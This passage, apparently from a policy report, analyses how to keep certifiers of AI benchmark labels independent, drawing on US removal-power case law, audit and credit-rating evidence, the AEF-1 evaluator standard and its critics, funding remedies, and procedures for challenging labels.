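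The Constitution gives executive power to one person, the President. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use that power act for the President, who cannot answer for their conduct unless he can dismiss them. Roberts found the same view in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster.

The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the same commission, and the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission's duties were mostly "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative", so its members did not exercise the President's power. Roberts replied that, under some 80 statutes, the commission now writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, all of which is executive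 work. In his view, all that was left of *Humphrey's* was that an agency with no executive power at all might stand outside the President's control, and the Court overruled the decision to the extent that it held anything more.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the framers had not settled on a general rule of dismissal at will, and that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's* for ninety years, giving agencies broad powers on the understanding that Presidents would not fully control them. The Court, she argued, had now removed that condition but left the powers in place. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared part of this concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports his view that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back.

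### What the ruling left open

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It voted five to four to keep their protection from dismissal, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court also held that a governor is entitled to notice and a chance to respond before dismissal. The exception is based on the history of the first two Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Sotomayor asked how closely a modern agency must resemble those banks to qualify. A labelling body has no such historical predecessor, so *Cook* would give it little legal help.

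The majority also declined to rule on "non-Article III courts" such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. Roberts wrote only that these courts raise a "different set of questions". Sotomayor asked why, since the Court treats judging inside the executive branch as an exercise of executive power.

The best precedent for protecting such judges is *Wiener v. United States* (1958). President Eisenhower wanted his own appointees on the War Claims Commission, which compensated people imprisoned or interned in the Second World War, so he dismissed Myron Wiener from it. Although the statute did not mention dismissal, the justices ruled unanimously for Wiener, reasoning that Congress could not have wanted people deciding individual claims to work under threat of removal. Roberts did not overrule *Wiener*, but he described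 it as the only case that had ever applied *Humphrey's*, to a "solely adjudicatory body", and remarked that its constitutional analysis took up one paragraph. Because *Wiener* has lost the precedent it relied on, it would be rash to found a new institution on it.

*Slaughter* did not address "inferior officers", whom a department head typically appoints and supervises. Decisions from 1886 and 1988 allow Congress to protect some of them from dismissal. Most administrative law judges probably belong to this group.

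### The fired immigration judges

The first big test of that question concerns immigration judges, who decide deportation cases for the Justice Department. They are not administrative law judges, and the general civil-service law that covers them allows dismissal "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". In February 2025 the department fired two of them, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, without giving a reason. Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026) reports that an official of the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled in their favour that August. The board itself ruled against them in March 2026.

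MSPB's *Case Report for March 27, 2026* (2026), a staff summary, says the board asked whether the employee was an inferior officer and, if so, whether the post carried only limited duties, with no policymaking or administrative authority. The board found that immigration judges are inferior officers and that their duties are not limited in this way. It gave weight to the fact that an immigration judge's ruling becomes the final decision of the United States if nobody appeals. The board confined its decision to these posts, but a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* expects it to extend to all administrative law judges.

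The Association of Administrative Law Judges objects that the Attorney General can review any immigration judge's decision, even without an appeal, and that these judges cannot set precedents. It relies on *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court addressed a flaw in the supervision of patent judges by letting a politically appointed director review their decisions, without changing the judges' job protection. The board rejected the comparison because it thought review of immigration judges was too limited and conditional.

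The dispute is still open in early December 2026. *Quick Take* (Ricketts, 2026) reports that the full Federal Circuit, an appeals court, will hear argument on 10 December. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported on 4 December that another dismissed judge's case may go ahead.

The board that decides whether an agency has good cause to dismiss these judges has lost its own protection. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported that another appeals court upheld the President's dismissal of a board member in December 2025. This may help the judges in court, because fewer protected officials now stand between them and the President. But it also weakens their protection, because board members can now lose their own jobs for ruling against an agency. A private body would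 have the same weakness if its chief executive could replace whoever rules on dismissals.

### Three routes for a public certifier

In *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals*, published in The Regulatory Review, Samuel Estreicher, a New York University law professor who filed a brief on Slaughter's side, proposes three ways to keep agency judging independent. The three proposals would have very different results for an American public body that certifies labels.

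**Advisory decisions.** An advisory verdict has no legal effect unless the party concerned accepts it or a court enforces it after considering the matter afresh. Estreicher considers advisory verdicts the safest option and cites *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T*, an 8–1 decision from the Supreme Court's 2025–26 term. The justices let the agency assess a penalty without a jury because the company could refuse to pay and make the government prove its case in court. The ruling concerned juries, not dismissal, so it supports this option only indirectly.

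A public labelling body on this model would publish labels that no developer has to use. The lack of binding force would matter less for it than for a court, because benchmark makers could adopt the labels voluntarily and developers could agree by contract to treat them as final. A regulator seeking to punish a developer for a false statement would have to prove the falsehood in court without relying on the label. Roberts's opinion also offers some support for this model. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and he noted that Congress has chartered bodies, such as Georgetown University, without giving them executive power. An institute that only researches claims and publishes its findings looks more like those bodies than like the Federal Trade Commission. Estreicher warns, though, that advisory bodies may struggle to attract able people.

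Congress could make certifiers inferior officers, whom a department head or court would appoint and could dismiss only for cause. Estreicher imagines a new Court of Administrative Adjudications that would select and discipline all administrative law judges. He sees a strong case that Congress may protect these judges from dismissal, at least if the President can dismiss whoever appoints them. It is unclear whether Congress could also protect the new court's members. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court let the chief judge of the Tax Court appoint lesser judges but did not address who could dismiss them.

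Under this arrangement, an official such as the Secretary of Commerce might appoint certifiers but be unable to fire them over an unwelcome label. The Secretary would probably need the power to overturn labels, because the Supreme Court in *Arthrex* treated such review as the way to keep officials like the certifiers accountable. A politician could then mark a well-supported scientific claim false, although the public would see who had done it and what the certifier had found. The outcome of the immigration judges' case will affect how safe this route is.

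**Purely adjudicative bodies.** The third route is an agency that only decides cases. It could not make binding rules, impose penalties or enforce its own orders, and the President could appoint a majority from his own party by the first midterm elections. The December 2025 ruling is a bad sign for this idea, because it also covered the National Labor Relations Board, which mostly decides cases. The law firm Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* predicts that *Slaughter* will end the labour board's protection from dismissal as well, though a dismissed member might still raise the question about non-Article III courts.

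A second problem for labels is that the body could settle a dispute about one claim but could not issue binding labelling rules. One such rule can determine thousands of labels, so whoever the President chose to write the rules would have more influence than the protected judges. Advisory labels avoid this problem because a body with no binding powers can publish its own rules along with its verdicts.

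On any of these routes, Congress could add procedural limits, such as the quorums and supermajority votes that the Congressional Research Service mentions. If a statute reserved seats for both parties and required a two-thirds vote to change a label, a President's appointees could not rewrite labels alone. But if the board deadlocked, wrong labels would stay in place.

### The case against insulation

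A certifier whom nobody can dismiss may not be accountable to anyone. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, people need to know whom to blame and whom to fire. He added that insulating agencies from the President does not insulate them from politics, because Congress's influence over them tends to grow. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) gives a mixed assessment of *Slaughter* but supports the oversight it gives Presidents over these agencies' regulations. The worry is greater for a private certifier, since no voter chose the people who appointed it. Its members might share a slant for years, pick like-minded successors and treat every criticism as an attack on their independence.

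The judges' association, whose members' jobs are at stake, replies that a superior should control decisions by reviewing them openly. If an agency head overturns a ruling, everyone can see whose decision it was, but if the head gets the ruling by threatening the judge's job, it looks like the judge's own. Reviewers at the Social Security Administration also check a sample of rulings before they take effect, whether or not anyone has appealed.

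This answer works well for single verdicts. It works less well against a slant spread over hundreds of labels, each defensible by itself, because reversing any one label would not correct the slant. Protection from dismissal should therefore have an end date.

### Choices for a private body

A private body can write whatever protection it likes into its charter and contracts. *Slaughter* restricts Congress, not a foundation or a university.

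Protection from dismissal matters less if a developer can pick sympathetic certifiers, because it then has no need to dismiss anyone. For example, if the body has nine certifiers, three outside institutions, such as a scientific academy, a statisticians' society and a consumer organisation, could each appoint three under published rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. Developers could object to a nominee on stated grounds but not veto one. The same institutions should choose the first nine certifiers, even if a developer pays to set up the body, because early choices shape the body's later work.

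Renewable terms create much the same pressure as the threat of dismissal. Suppose a certifier earns $150,000 a year and hopes to be reappointed for three more years. If one unwelcome verdict lowers her chance of renewal by two percentage points, it costs her $9,000 in expected income. In *Starrs v. Ruxton* (1999), a Scottish court considered part-time judges on one-year appointments, whose renewal depended heavily on the head of the prosecution service. The court held that they were not an independent tribunal, even though nobody had shown that any of them was biased.

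A single six-year term avoids the problem. If one certifier from each institution leaves every two years, the body always has experienced members. Even someone who gained control of all three institutions would need two rounds of appointments to install a majority, which would take between two and four years. The drawbacks are losing good certifiers just when they know the work best and having to find enough qualified people willing to serve. Routine labellers, who may number in the hundreds, can have shorter contracts that renew automatically unless a listed ground for non-renewal applies. Britain uses a similar arrangement for its part-time judges.

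Certifiers should be dismissed only for incapacity, misconduct, a concealed conflict of interest, persistent failure to do the work, or an error rate far above that of colleagues labelling comparable claims. The last ground is open to abuse because anyone who dislikes a verdict can call it an error, so reviewers should recheck a random sample of labels without knowing who made each one. The certifier should get notice of the charge and a chance to answer it, and the decision should rest with people whom neither management nor a developer can replace. The charter also has to cover the abolition of posts, or management could declare one certifier redundant and hire a replacement under another title. If money runs short, the body can choose by lot who leaves.

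A manager who chooses which certifiers hear each claim can do as much damage as one who can dismiss them. Suppose three of the nine certifiers are known to favour "unsettled" for contested claims about nutrition. A manager who picks the panel of three for each dispute could put all three on it. If panels were drawn at random, all three would sit together in one panel out of 84 on average, and at least two of them would sit together in about 23 per cent of panels.

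Some claims need a specialist, so the draw should be limited to people with the right knowledge and no conflict of interest. The 2007 Act requires the head of the British tribunals to publish a policy on choosing members for cases, and a labelling body can publish a similar policy for choosing certifiers. Once a certifier has drafted a verdict, management should be able to reassign the claim only if the certifier is ill or a conflict of interest is newly discovered, and should record the reason beside the label.

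## Paying certifiers and limiting their ties to developers

A charter can stop a developer from dismissing certifiers or choosing who hears a claim. But if the developer funds the certifying body and can stop paying, it keeps much of that power.

### The price of a harsh verdict

Suppose Alder, one of the invented developers, pays a small firm $200,000 a year to certify labels, under an arrangement that would normally last another five years. The firm is about to give a verdict that will lower the score of Alder's model. If that verdict makes Alder 30 percentage points more likely to end the contract at once, it costs the firm 0.3 × 5 × $200,000, or $300,000, in expected income. A firm that depends on Alder's contract would bear that whole loss, while a firm with plenty of other work could move its staff to another client and lose only its profit, which comes to $60,000 at a margin of 20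 per cent.

Rechecking some verdicts counters this pressure only if the checks are frequent. Let *V* be the value of the remaining contract, here $1 million. Let *h* be the added chance of losing it after a harsh verdict, and *c* the chance that a check exposes a falsely lenient verdict and the firm loses the contract as a result. A truthful harsh verdict costs the firm *hV* on average and a false lenient one costs *cV*, so the firm is better off telling the truth only when *c* is greater than *h*. If checks expose 20 per cent of false verdicts, a false verdict costs $200,000 on average, $100,000 less than a truthful harsh one. Checks would have to expose more than 30 per cent, or carry a penalty worse than losing one contract. If somebody other than Alder decides whether the firm is paid, *h* falls to zero and even occasional checks are enough.

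Alder could get leniency from a certifier without asking for it. In Murrie's experiment, the lawyer who hired the forensic experts only hinted that he might have more work for them, and their scores still favoured his side on average.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator's help, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to an alternative system.

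Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, and auditors did not know in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors were also paid more if their readings agreed better with these back-checks.

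The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. False readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

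Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Plant owners could no longer rely on a lenient report, and for the worst polluters, cleaning up became cheaper than risking a penalty. A developer whose certifier stops being lenient has a similar reason to improve its model.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the pool, random assignment, back-checks and bonuses. These measures seem to support each other, since back-checks at the Gujarat rate would not have outweighed a 30-point threat to Alder's contract. A second engineer can also measure the true level of particulates, and a certifier can recheck a claim about a poverty rate in the same way. But two careful people may disagree about whether a medical dispute is real, and a bonus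 for agreeing with the checker would then reward guessing the checker's opinion. Bonuses should therefore be limited to claims that a machine or a record can settle.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for environmental audits in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers had kept working with Indian agencies to promote their findings.

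### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings through subscriptions. The large American agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. They switched at different times, so researchers could compare the two payment models.

John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds from the 1970s. Moody's was already charging issuers, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In those years Moody's ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where the agency expected larger fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker.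 A general improvement in the economy would not explain why Standard & Poor's ratings caught up just when it began charging issuers, though the comparison is not a randomised experiment.

The conflict was probably worse for mortgage securities, because a few banks brought the agencies a lot of business and could take the next deal elsewhere. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by issuers only partly explains this, because the agencies also used models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide.

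In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a neutral board would assign each new structured finance security to a rating agency. The SEC reported in 2012 but never set one up. Having investors pay for ratings again would also create a conflict of interest, because an investor who already holds a bond wants it rated highly. A certifier would face the same conflict if it were funded by companies that have built products on one developer's model.

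### What OpenAI's money bought in FrontierMath

A funder can gain an advantage without changing any labels. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, announced the benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI did not mention in the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work.

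On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2 per cent. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support that day in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about this support. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the freedom to tell contributors.

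Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was finishing a set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Epoch also promised to be open with contributors about funding and access from the start of future projects.

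OpenAI's rivals were competing on a benchmark whose answers OpenAI could read. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and mathematical answers leave graders little room to favour a developer. The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those used in December, so this result doesn't prove that the December figure was wrong. But it shows why outsiders want a test that the developer hasn't run itself.

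A labelling body that accepts a developer's money should refuse any contract term that hides the funder's name, and should state in writing that the developer may not train on the test labels. It should not give a funder the answer key to a comparative test before the funder's rivals receive it. If a developer wants labels for training, the body can sell it a separate set without showing it the test labels.

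### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of organisations that test AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists its founding members, which include the research institute RAND and the nonprofit evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio. In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation to count as independent. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. AEF-1 applies to people who test whole systems, but nearly all its rules on independence would also suit people who certify labels.

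Section 2.2 bars the company whose system is under test from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator may accept a fee from that company, but the clause doesn't specify what share of the evaluator's income the fee must reach to count as control.

Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 also requires it to disclose the potential conflicts in each evaluation, with the help of a checklist. Item 3 of the checklist covers shares in the evaluator held by a competitor of the tested company. Item 5 covers staff on the evaluation who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor.

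SecureBio, which tests whether models could help somebody make a biological weapon, has published an account of how it applies the rest of the standard. It accepts no funding that depends on its results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. A developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information, but can't remove findings for being unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers whether the removals affect its conclusions.

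The rule on contingent funding would forbid Alder from paying a bonus for a lenient verdict. It wouldn't affect the $300,000 in the worked example, because that fee is fixed and only the renewal is in doubt. In September 2026 the Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. The letter says that evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's should have no other significant commercial business with it, and that their funding should be secure enough to survive an unflattering report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it.

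### Transluce's disclosed income

Transluce has put numbers on its own ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives these shares of its revenue for 2025:

| Source | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Personal holdings of Anthropic employees | 32% |
| Personal holdings of OpenAI employees | 6% |
| AI developers as organisations | 0% |

All the money from the employees came as unrestricted donations. As an organisation, Transluce holds no shares in developers, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. It recuses anyone who works for the developer under test or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce therefore has no contract with Anthropic to lose, and Anthropic cannot order its staff to stop donating.

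The donors may still care how an evaluation turns out, because employees of a developer usually hold shares in it. Such employees gave Transluce nearly a third of its income. Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's, which also matters in a comparison between the two companies. Readers can discount the findings for that only because Transluce published the figures.

The policy also defines a "developer employee" narrowly, as somebody who worked for a developer at the time of the donation. Neither a founder who had left with a large block of shares nor an outside investor would count towards the 38 per cent.

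### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

That gap is close to the centre of a dispute that began in late November 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the Forum's members. He says the investors fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and a charity-funded group called "Cleaner Futures".

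Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that his concern is the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and whether the public can be expected to trust it. He uses the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust an assessment materially less. People involved in the Forum responded by referring him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, about its loopholes.

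Item 5 of the checklist covers only people who "simultaneously" work for a developer. Bak-Coleman rightly objects that this wording misses an evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

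He cites METR's own list of disclosures for the talks, so METR did disclose them under the general duty in section 2.4, though not in answer to the checklist question. But that duty lets evaluators decide what is relevant. In another of his examples, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report covering OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't show this. The scientific journal *PNAS* avoids the problem by asking authors about the previous 48 months. A labelling body should also ask about a fixed period. If a certifier begins talking to a developer about a job, they should stop deciding labels that affect that developer on the same day.

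**Rivals' stakes.** Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under test but doesn't address control by its competitors. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, item 3 requires Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 doesn't bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control. The omission is still odd, because a rival gains when the tested company gets a bad result. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote.

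**Relatives.** AEF-1 counts shares held by a spouse or dependant. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and then assesses the company while his sister offers him a job. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this, but the general duty to disclose potential conflicts surely would if he were honest. Adding more relatives to the list would help, though no list will cover every close friend.

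Bak-Coleman also complains that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. None of the clauses he quotes requires an evaluator to find out what its donors own. This is awkward to do because a donor may itself be a charity with dozens of donors, but an evaluator could limit the question to anyone who supplies more than, say, 5 per cent of the evaluator's income.

**Future access.** An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model needs the developer to grant access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work describing the pressure researchers in this position feel to avoid findings that might lose them access. Developers can have influence even over evaluators they don't pay. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could still review and edit the summary before METR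 approved the final text. In the November assessment, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators, so it cannot require a developer to invite an evaluator back. In its September letter, the Forum asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, but the letter includes no way to enforce this.

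Bak-Coleman's examples show ties that could have influenced evaluators, but they include no case of someone softening a finding because of those ties. This limits his case against existing evaluations, since a tie doesn't prove that a result is false. It matters less when designing a new certifying body, because the designers can exclude most of these ties in advance without accusing anyone.

A certifier of labels also depends less on developers for access than an evaluator of systems does. It can establish the constitutional capital of Bolivia, for example, without anybody's permission. It needs a developer's cooperation only for claims about that developer's own models or private data, and it can demand that access in the funding contract, for the contract's whole term. It does, however, need developers to use its labels. Developers should commit to a benchmark before they know how their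 models score on it, because otherwise they can drop any benchmark they dislike.

### Comparing the remedies

The available remedies deal with different conflicts, and none covers them all.

| Remedy | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secret ties | The same ties, now public |
| Cooling-off period | A job just left or about to start | Shares, donors and old loyalties |
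| Income cap | Dependence on one payer | Pressure from several payers with the same interest |
| Pooled fund | One developer's power over a certifier's fee | The threat to leave the fund |
| Levy | The threat to leave the fund | Pressure from whoever sets the levy |
| Random assignment | The developer's choice of certifier | A slant that all the certifiers share |

**Disclosure** is easy, and every other remedy depends on it. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for evaluators to report how they were selected, how they were paid and what conflicts they have. But disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when the listeners knew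 about this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A certifier should therefore use disclosure to find conflicts and then remove them.

**Cooling-off periods** keep people from judging a company they have just left or hope to join. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for moves in both directions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests them for another purpose, protecting a developer's secrets.

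The certifier bears the expense of a temporary ban on working for developers. In Bak-Coleman's story, the job offer quadruples the evaluator's salary. A certifier earning $150,000 who had to wait a year for such a job would give up $450,000 in extra pay, and some of the best candidates would refuse to become certifiers on those terms. The certifying body can reduce this loss by applying the ban only to developers whose models her labels affected, and by paying part of her salary while she waits.

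**Income caps** help a certifier survive losing a client over a harsh verdict. If Alder's $200,000 is all the firm earns, losing it closes the firm, but if it is a tenth of the firm's income, a few people have to find other work. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's income for two years running. Such a cap would be hard for certifiers to meet because few companies build leading AI models. A certifier with five developers as clients could get at most 75 per cent of its income from them and would have to find the rest elsewhere. The cap should also count income from any other services the certifier sells to a developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from the energy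 company Enron while it audited Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other work that auditors may do for their audit clients.

**A pooled fund** comes closest to the Gujarat design. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. Salaries for nine certifiers at $150,000 each would total $1.35 million a year, so a single $10 million contribution would cover a year's salaries about seven times over, leaving plenty for rechecks and paid critics.

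The contributors could still act together, or one could withdraw after a harsh verdict. If five developers pay equal shares, one withdrawal would cut the fund's income by 20 per cent. Developers should therefore commit their money for several years at a time, on dates that don't coincide with major releases, and the fund should keep a year's spending in reserve. Koivula and Tlaie would let the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, start the fund. The Forum could collect the money but should have no say in who receives it.

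**A levy** is a pooled fund that nobody can leave. The American board that oversees company auditors gets most of its money from a fee that listed companies must pay. If a levy funded a labelling body, an offended developer could not withdraw its money, but the body would still be exposed to pressure from the legislature that sets the rate and the officials who can hold up the money. After *Slaughter*, an American agency that distributed the money would probably answer to the President as well.

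The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes that ruling as a reason to leave the testing to private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign their work, funded by fees from developers that opt in. The optional fee gives this plan the same weakness as a pooled fund, and placing the clearinghouse in the federal government exposes it to politics, as with a levy. Developers would not choose their own auditors, though, whereas the new Illinois law lets them. Under that law, the largest developers will have to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors will still have a reason to please the developers that hire them.

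**Random assignment** removes the reward for leniency, because a certifier who pleases a developer is no more likely to get that developer's next case. It also stops developers from choosing a certifier they expect to be lenient. It works only if developers cannot reject the certifier they are assigned, except by showing a conflict of interest. It also requires a large enough pool of qualified certifiers, and it does not address certifiers who own shares in the developer or views that the whole pool shares.

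Most of these remedies are compatible, and a labelling body could adopt several when it is founded. Developers would pay into a fund under five-year commitments, and trustees from outside the industry would use the money to pay certifiers fixed salaries. The random draws, rechecks and ban on owning developers' shares described in earlier sections would still apply, and certifiers would observe a waiting period both before and after the job.

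The body can also accept donations on published terms. Under a cap of 10 per cent of income on gifts from any one developer's current and former staff, an organisation with Transluce's 2025 accounts would have to replace more than a fifth of its revenue. That would be hard for a young organisation, which is a reason to have the fund in place before the certifiers start work.

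## Deciding a disputed label

A certifier who is well paid and safe from dismissal will still get some labels wrong. The certifying body therefore needs a way to hear challenges from others and to change a label when the challenge is sound.

### What challenges add

Benchmark makers often have experts label each claim once and then treat the labels as fixed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that practice on long AI-written research reports. PhD students checked sentences from reports in their own specialties. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden checks whose answers the researchers already knew. Most of these contained an error the researchers had planted, for example by swapping the findings of two papers. Working alone, the students got 60.8 per cent of the hidden checks right.

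The researchers then let AI fact-checkers challenge the labels. A fact-checker that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence and a written argument. The student compared these with the reasons for the existing label, then kept or changed the label. The researchers scored the fact-checker only after that decision. After three rounds, each with a stronger fact-checker, accuracy on the hidden checks reached 90.9 per cent. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change of task, because an expert who compares two arguments no longer has to find all the evidence alone.

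Huang and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to work out what would have happened if the students had reviewed only some of the disputes.

| Share of disputes reviewed | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

A body short of money could therefore leave a quarter of its disputes unreviewed each round and still reach nearly the same accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher in the second round and slightly lower in the third when an AI reviewer had to agree with the student before any label was changed. The three rounds of review together took about half as much expert time as the first labelling.

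In the first round, the student was wrong and the fact-checker right on 28 per cent of the hidden checks, and the student accepted the correction in four-fifths of those cases. The student was right and the fact-checker wrong on another 16 per cent, and the student gave way in about one-sixth of those. Both were wrong on a further 11 per cent, and none of those labels improved, because a challenge procedure cannot correct a mistake that both sides share.

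Some of the improvement in the headline figures may just reflect students' growing willingness to call claims unsupported. Of the 143 hidden checks, 120 contained planted errors, so a student who called every one unsupported would have scored 84 per cent. The researchers had also built the fact-checker that made the challenges in the second and third rounds. It later came first on the benchmark that its arguments had helped to revise, with 83.4 per cent against 69.1 per cent for the best rival. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that revisions can tune a benchmark to a challenger's habits, and plan a fresh expert review whenever revisions exceed 5 per cent of the verdicts. The risk of such tuning is greater when the challenger is a developer with a product to sell.

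### From challenge to draft verdict

Anyone should be able to challenge a published label, including a rival developer, a person named in the claim or a reader with no stake in it. The challenger should say what the label ought to be and either supply new evidence or point out a specific flaw in the reasons for the current label. The body then posts the challenge, notifies the developers that use the label and anyone named in the claim, and sets a deadline for replies. Everyone involved should see everything the others submit.

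An American dispute about livestock shows what goes wrong without that exchange. The Secretary of Agriculture could cap the fees of firms that bought and sold animals at stockyards, but only after a "full hearing". In 1933 he capped the fees in Kansas City. The firms sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear". It ruled that the firms must have a chance to prove their allegation, and that the order was invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary had not.

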